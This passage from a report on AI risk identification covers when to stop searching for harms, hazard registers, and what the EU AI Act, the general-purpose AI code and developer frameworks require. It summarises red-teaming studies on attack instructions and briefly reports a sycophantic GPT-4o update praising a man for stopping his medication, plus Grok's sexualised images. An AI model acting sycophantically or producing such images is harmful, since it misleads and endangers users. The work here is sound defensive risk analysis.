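The clinics could therefore give the same method to two similar groups and treat the formula's result as a rough minimum. If the groups find 50 events and the formula gives 90, there are probably many left to find, provided the events were matched correctly. A result of 52 would tell the clinics very little, because the true number could still be much higher. The formula is a poor fit for an interview list and an FMEA, because those ought to differ.

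### Signs that it may be time to stop

Most teams will decide when to stop by looking at how many new events they are finding. Suppose the clinics hold four SWIFT workshops, each taking ten hours of staff time, and these add 30, 12, 5 and 2 events. The last two events took five hours each to find, so a fifth workshop seems a poor use of time. But if all four groups worked from the same diagram, they may only have found most of the events that diagram can suggest. If a fifth workshop with different starting material would add nine events, stopping after four would be too early.

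A red team that stops finding problems may also need a different brief. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each to the same automated attacker, producing 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that explicitly defined the harm did worse. The study measured successful attacks rather than the number of different harms found, but its results are a good reason for the clinics to rewrite the brief before concluding that nothing is left to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can also change what a red team finds.

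A test that finds no harmful replies is more informative about common harms than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a test should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and both rates seem equally likely beforehand. After 520 prompts with no harmful reply, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the choice is instead between one in 100 and one in 200, 458 prompts with no harmful reply make the odds of the higher rate ten times smaller.

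At the clinics, a mistake that affects one message in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in a test of 500 messages. Testing thousands more ordinary messages would help, but testing for a specific event usually takes far fewer attempts. Kaur gives an example of a procedure that triggers the harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one. If it fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that cause no harm, assuming a harm rate of one in 1,000 for an unsafe model and half that for a safe one. The clinics can only design such a test for an event they have already thought of, so they can't use it to check whether their list is complete.

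After launch, the receptionist's log provides another way to estimate how much remains unseen. Good-Turing estimation, which dates from 1953, does this using the things seen only once. If the log has 200 entries and 30 of them describe a kind of mistake that appears nowhere else in it, the chance that the next entry will be a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this approach to situations that a machine-learning system has met too rarely to handle reliably. The estimate measures only how often new kinds of mistake will turn up, so a low figure would offer little reassurance about a rare mistake that could kill someone. It also depends on the log being a fair sample, which it won't be if the receptionist records only the mistakes that annoy her.

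The decision to stop should also depend on how severe the latest finds are. If the last workshop added two events that both end in a death, the clinics should keep looking, but they have a better case for stopping if it added two ways for a patient to arrive at the wrong entrance. These judgements are rough, so it helps to have two people make them separately. In the defence project, the companies gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. They were three levels apart on two hazards, which one company considered negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the large disagreements came from differences between their designs, such as more toxic materials in one of them.

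A reasonable rule for the clinics is to stop for now when two sessions in a row, with different people and different starting material, add nothing that would change the design, the tests or the launch date. They should also set a budget beforehand. If the money runs out first, the register should record this as the reason for stopping and list the areas nobody examined. Otherwise, a later reader may assume that the clinics examined those areas and found nothing.

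### Keeping serious events visible

A long search creates a different danger, which is that nobody deals with what it found. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review of the accident, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

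The aircraft's safety documents already listed a catastrophic fire in that area as Hazard H73. According to the summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The review attributes this to poor planning and rushed work, not the length of the list. Still, when so many entries are unfinished, it is hard to see which could bring down an aircraft.

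The clinics can put every unresolved event that could kill or seriously injure someone on the first page of their register, with the name of the person responsible and a date for their decision. Events whose severity nobody has assessed belong there too. The remaining entries can go on later pages, grouped by the part of the service they affect. The clinics shouldn't shorten the register by deleting the entries that seem least likely, since nobody has properly estimated their likelihood yet.

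Upkeep has to be quick, because the people who do it are usually busy. BMJ Group reports on a survey of NHS organisations in England, which found that 70% of the 14,848 digital health technologies they were using had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. The 211 organisations that responded had an average of one full-time clinical safety officer each, or about 70 technologies per officer. If the clinics' register has 60 entries and each takes ten minutes to review, a full review takes one person ten hours. That is manageable every three months, but probably not every week.

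Resolved events should stay in the register. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells teams to close and mark hazards that are no longer relevant, never to delete them, and to keep the log for as long as the system exists. Suppose the clinics add patients' names to their texts and close the entry about the shared phone. Two years later, a new privacy officer wants to remove the names. If the entry is still there, the officer can see why they were added.

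### When to search again

Every entry depends on assumptions, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a whole safety assessment may become invalid when its assumptions fail. The clinics should therefore write each assumption so that someone can notice when it stops being true. For example, a manager can check "a nurse reads the queue by noon every day, including holidays" against the rota, but "staffing is adequate" is too vague to check.

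Changes that should reopen the search immediately include a new version of the language model, a clinic in a new town, and any new power for the assistant, such as renewing prescriptions. If the assistant starts renewing prescriptions, the clinics can review the entries that involve medicines, run an FMEA and an STPA of the new function, and ask a pharmacist what patients do when a renewal is late.

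Other changes are too gradual to trigger a review. The number of families who share a phone may rise a little each year, or nurses may slowly come to trust the assistant's sorting and read the queue less carefully. Only regular reviews can catch these changes, so the register needs a date for the next one even if nothing seems to have changed.

Entries in the receptionist's log can also give the clinics a reason to reopen the search. Most entries will match an event already in the register and show that the event is more common than people thought. When an entry matches nothing in the register, the clinics should add it and then work out which method could have found it. If interviewing the night staff could have found it, and nobody has ever interviewed them, the clinics know to do that next.

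## What do laws, standards and developers' own frameworks require?

Official texts on AI risk generally require an organisation to look for harms, but few prescribe how. The clinics could search thoroughly and keep a careful register without knowing whether they had met their legal duties, and they could also meet those duties by doing far less.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sorting emergency patients, so if the clinics were in Europe, their assistant might well qualify. Article 9 requires continuous risk management for every high-risk system, from development until the end of its use.

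The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must then estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and evaluate any other risks revealed by data collected after launch.

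Misuse therefore appears only at the estimation stage. A provider still has to look for misuse, because it can't estimate a risk it hasn't identified, but one that followed the steps literally might start looking too late. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an annotated copy of the article, includes the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, which covers "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" as well as human behaviour. The ISO/IEC guide's definition mentions only human behaviour, so the Act's would more clearly cover patients' own AI agents sending the clinics an alarming message every hour.

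Another paragraph limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. The message that nobody reads over a holiday weekend is within this limit, because the provider can change what the assistant tells the patient. The man without a smartphone who can't get through to the busy nurse may be outside it, because he probably needs a second nurse. A provider can't judge whether a risk is within the limit until it has found the risk, so it should apply the limit after the search.

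Article 9 also requires testing, but mainly to choose safeguards and to check that the system performs consistently against measures set in advance. Such tests work well for known events but are poor at revealing new ones. A more helpful paragraph of the article requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact when applied together. These include accuracy and cybersecurity, so a provider would have a reason to ask how a ten-minute sign-out affects advice about warfarin.

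The article does not specify which methods to use or how many. A provider could rely on a single workshop, as long as the workshop found the reasonably foreseeable risks.

Article 9 doesn't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

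Two other provisions of the same regulation matter for finding harms. The first applies when a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. A list of these would be very useful to the clinics, whose search for triggering conditions starts from such a list. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and a sentence in its terms may be enough to rule them out.

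The second is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on marketing certain systems that make realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this purpose, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A company therefore can't escape the ban by not having thought about the misuse. The ban applies only to images that expose intimate parts or are sexually explicit, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would probably fall outside it.

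### The code for the most advanced models

The language model underneath the assistant comes under different rules. The AI Act has separate duties for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Companies may choose another way, and the Commission could enforce the duties from August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

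The chapter deals with "systemic" risks. These are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company that signs the code agrees to identify them in four steps:

1. It lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider general information, what it knows about this model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
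2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.
3. It adds four risks whatever the analysis found: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
4. It writes scenarios for every risk on the resulting list.

The code lists many possible sources of risk besides a model's capabilities, including the model's tendencies, the tools it can access, the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the people or places affected.

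The code's wording on methods is more permissive. Signatories gather general information "using methods such as" literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels and interviews with the public, so they can choose among these and need not interview anyone. But their tests of the model must "include open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour, and this is compulsory because, under the code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum. A company has to use several kinds of information, but it could collect most of them before release without speaking to anyone the model might harm.

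The company must also send the AI Office a report describing how it identified risks and what it assumed about how others would use the model. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the assumptions in the clinics' register, although the code doesn't explicitly require the company to report which areas nobody examined. CSET notes that a company must go through the whole process before releasing a model and again before a significant update.

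Article 9 and the code cover quite different harms. The table assumes that the clinics' assistant counts as high-risk, and some of the answers are open to argument:

| Event | Article 9 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads an urgent message over a holiday weekend | Yes | No, the effect is local |
| A former husband learns when his ex-wife's appointment is | Probably, as foreseeable misuse | No |
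| A man without a smartphone can't reach the nurse | Doubtful, because better design may not help him | No |
| ChatGPT congratulates a man for stopping his medication | Probably not, because a general chatbot isn't usually high-risk | The company has to consider public mental health but may decide the risk isn't systemic |
| Criminals use the underlying model to attack hospitals' computers | No, the assistant plays no part | Yes, as a compulsory risk |

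The fourth row is the most worrying because the sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached a huge number of people, yet a company could follow both texts and still leave that event off its final list.

### Voluntary frameworks and standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four parts, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Identifying potential harms falls mostly under Map, which begins with the system's setting. Ziosi and colleagues explain that organisations should specify why they are developing the system, who has a stake in it and which features of its surroundings will matter.

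Map also calls for a team with varied expertise and for a record of the limits of the system's knowledge. It bases the list of possible impacts on expected use, past uses in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. An organisation that followed all this would use several methods, even though the framework doesn't require any particular one.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, applies ISO's general approach to risk management to AI. It recommends identifying events from incident reports on similar systems, market data, usability studies, and interviews with internal and external experts. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how a system and its foreseeable uses could affect individuals and society, including when to do the assessment and how to document it. Both are guidance without formal requirements, so an organisation can't fail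 an audit against either.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI standards were designed for systems with a narrow purpose. They also find no standard way to list everything a system depends on when its parts come from different suppliers, so problems where the parts meet can be missed. The clinics have this problem because neither standard specifies who should check the effects when the outside company changes the model but the clinics' instructions stay the same.

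### What developers look for

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers focus on a system's capabilities over the setting in which it is used. They classify this as a failure to put agreed ideas into practice, because established risk management already includes the setting. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, agrees that evaluating systemic risks requires more than capability tests. Ziosi and colleagues based their finding on frameworks from 2025, and developers revise these documents often.

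Two of those frameworks largely support it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' practices with the EU code and found that Anthropic's threat modelling covers a model's capabilities, deployment and security. At the deployment stage, Anthropic maps the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system. This would not identify harms that involve no adversary, such as those arising from a shared phone or an empty nurses' rota. The institute found no public safety framework for several of the companies it compared.

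The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A company's safety work extends beyond its framework, though. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, covers tests for sycophancy, invented facts, health questions and performance in different languages. These tests would have been relevant to the GPT-4o update and to the clinics. But they mostly measure how the model replies, so they support the narrower claim that developers examine the model more carefully than the setting in which it is used.

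OpenAI uses a set of criteria to justify its narrow focus. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion is the most persuasive. A company can correct a rude chatbot after complaints but can't undo an epidemic, so it makes sense to search hardest for irreversible disasters. A model developer also knows little about the thousands of places where customers will use its model, and customers such as clinics are better placed to examine their own uses of it.

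This division of labour works only if customers do their part and the developer gives them the information they need. The requirement that a risk be measurable is a poor guide to what a company should look for. In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it was hard to see in the company's results. A developer that looks only for risks it can already measure will keep missing harms of this kind. It would be better to require measurability when setting a threshold for release, but not when listing the risks to look for.

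### The American commitments of late 2026

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary and, as Reuters describes them, specify who will do the checking and by when, but not how to search for harms. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could fill this gap.

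An auditor instructed to check only whether a company followed its own framework will accept the framework's choice of risks. To find risks the framework leaves out, the auditor needs permission to look beyond it.

### Detailed rules or general duties?

Regulators disagree about how much to prescribe. Feakins and colleagues defend the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It comes from a regulatory tradition that sets goals and lets companies decide how to meet them. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn such arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. A detailed rule can also waste time. If the law required a HAZOP for every chatbot, for example, a clinic would have to spend 12 hours discussing one that only gives directions to the car park.

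But general duties don't prevent useless paperwork. Feakins and colleagues themselves warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. The fire hazard was included in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case but had not been resolved.

General duties also let a company look for harms only where it expects to find none. Under the EU code, for example, signatories write an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail. xAI had considered sexualised deepfakes before the Grok scandal, so it could have argued that it had met a general duty to assess them. Only a close reader of the assessment would have noticed that it overlooked large numbers of ordinary users. Ziosi and colleagues add that when duties depend on how a system is classified, companies have an incentive to get it into a category with fewer duties.

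The evidence is too weak to justify requiring any one method by law, and doing so could lock in the wrong one for years. The case is stronger for requiring a company to run at least two searches for potential harms that start from different material, to consult people outside the company, and to record which areas it left out. These requirements would suit almost any method, and an outsider could check whether the company had met them.

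An auditor could also test how well a company searches for harms by checking how many of the mechanisms behind past incidents appear in its register. A company could inflate its score by adding thousands of vague entries, so the auditor should count only those that describe who gets hurt and how. The auditor could then ask to see what the company did about each one.
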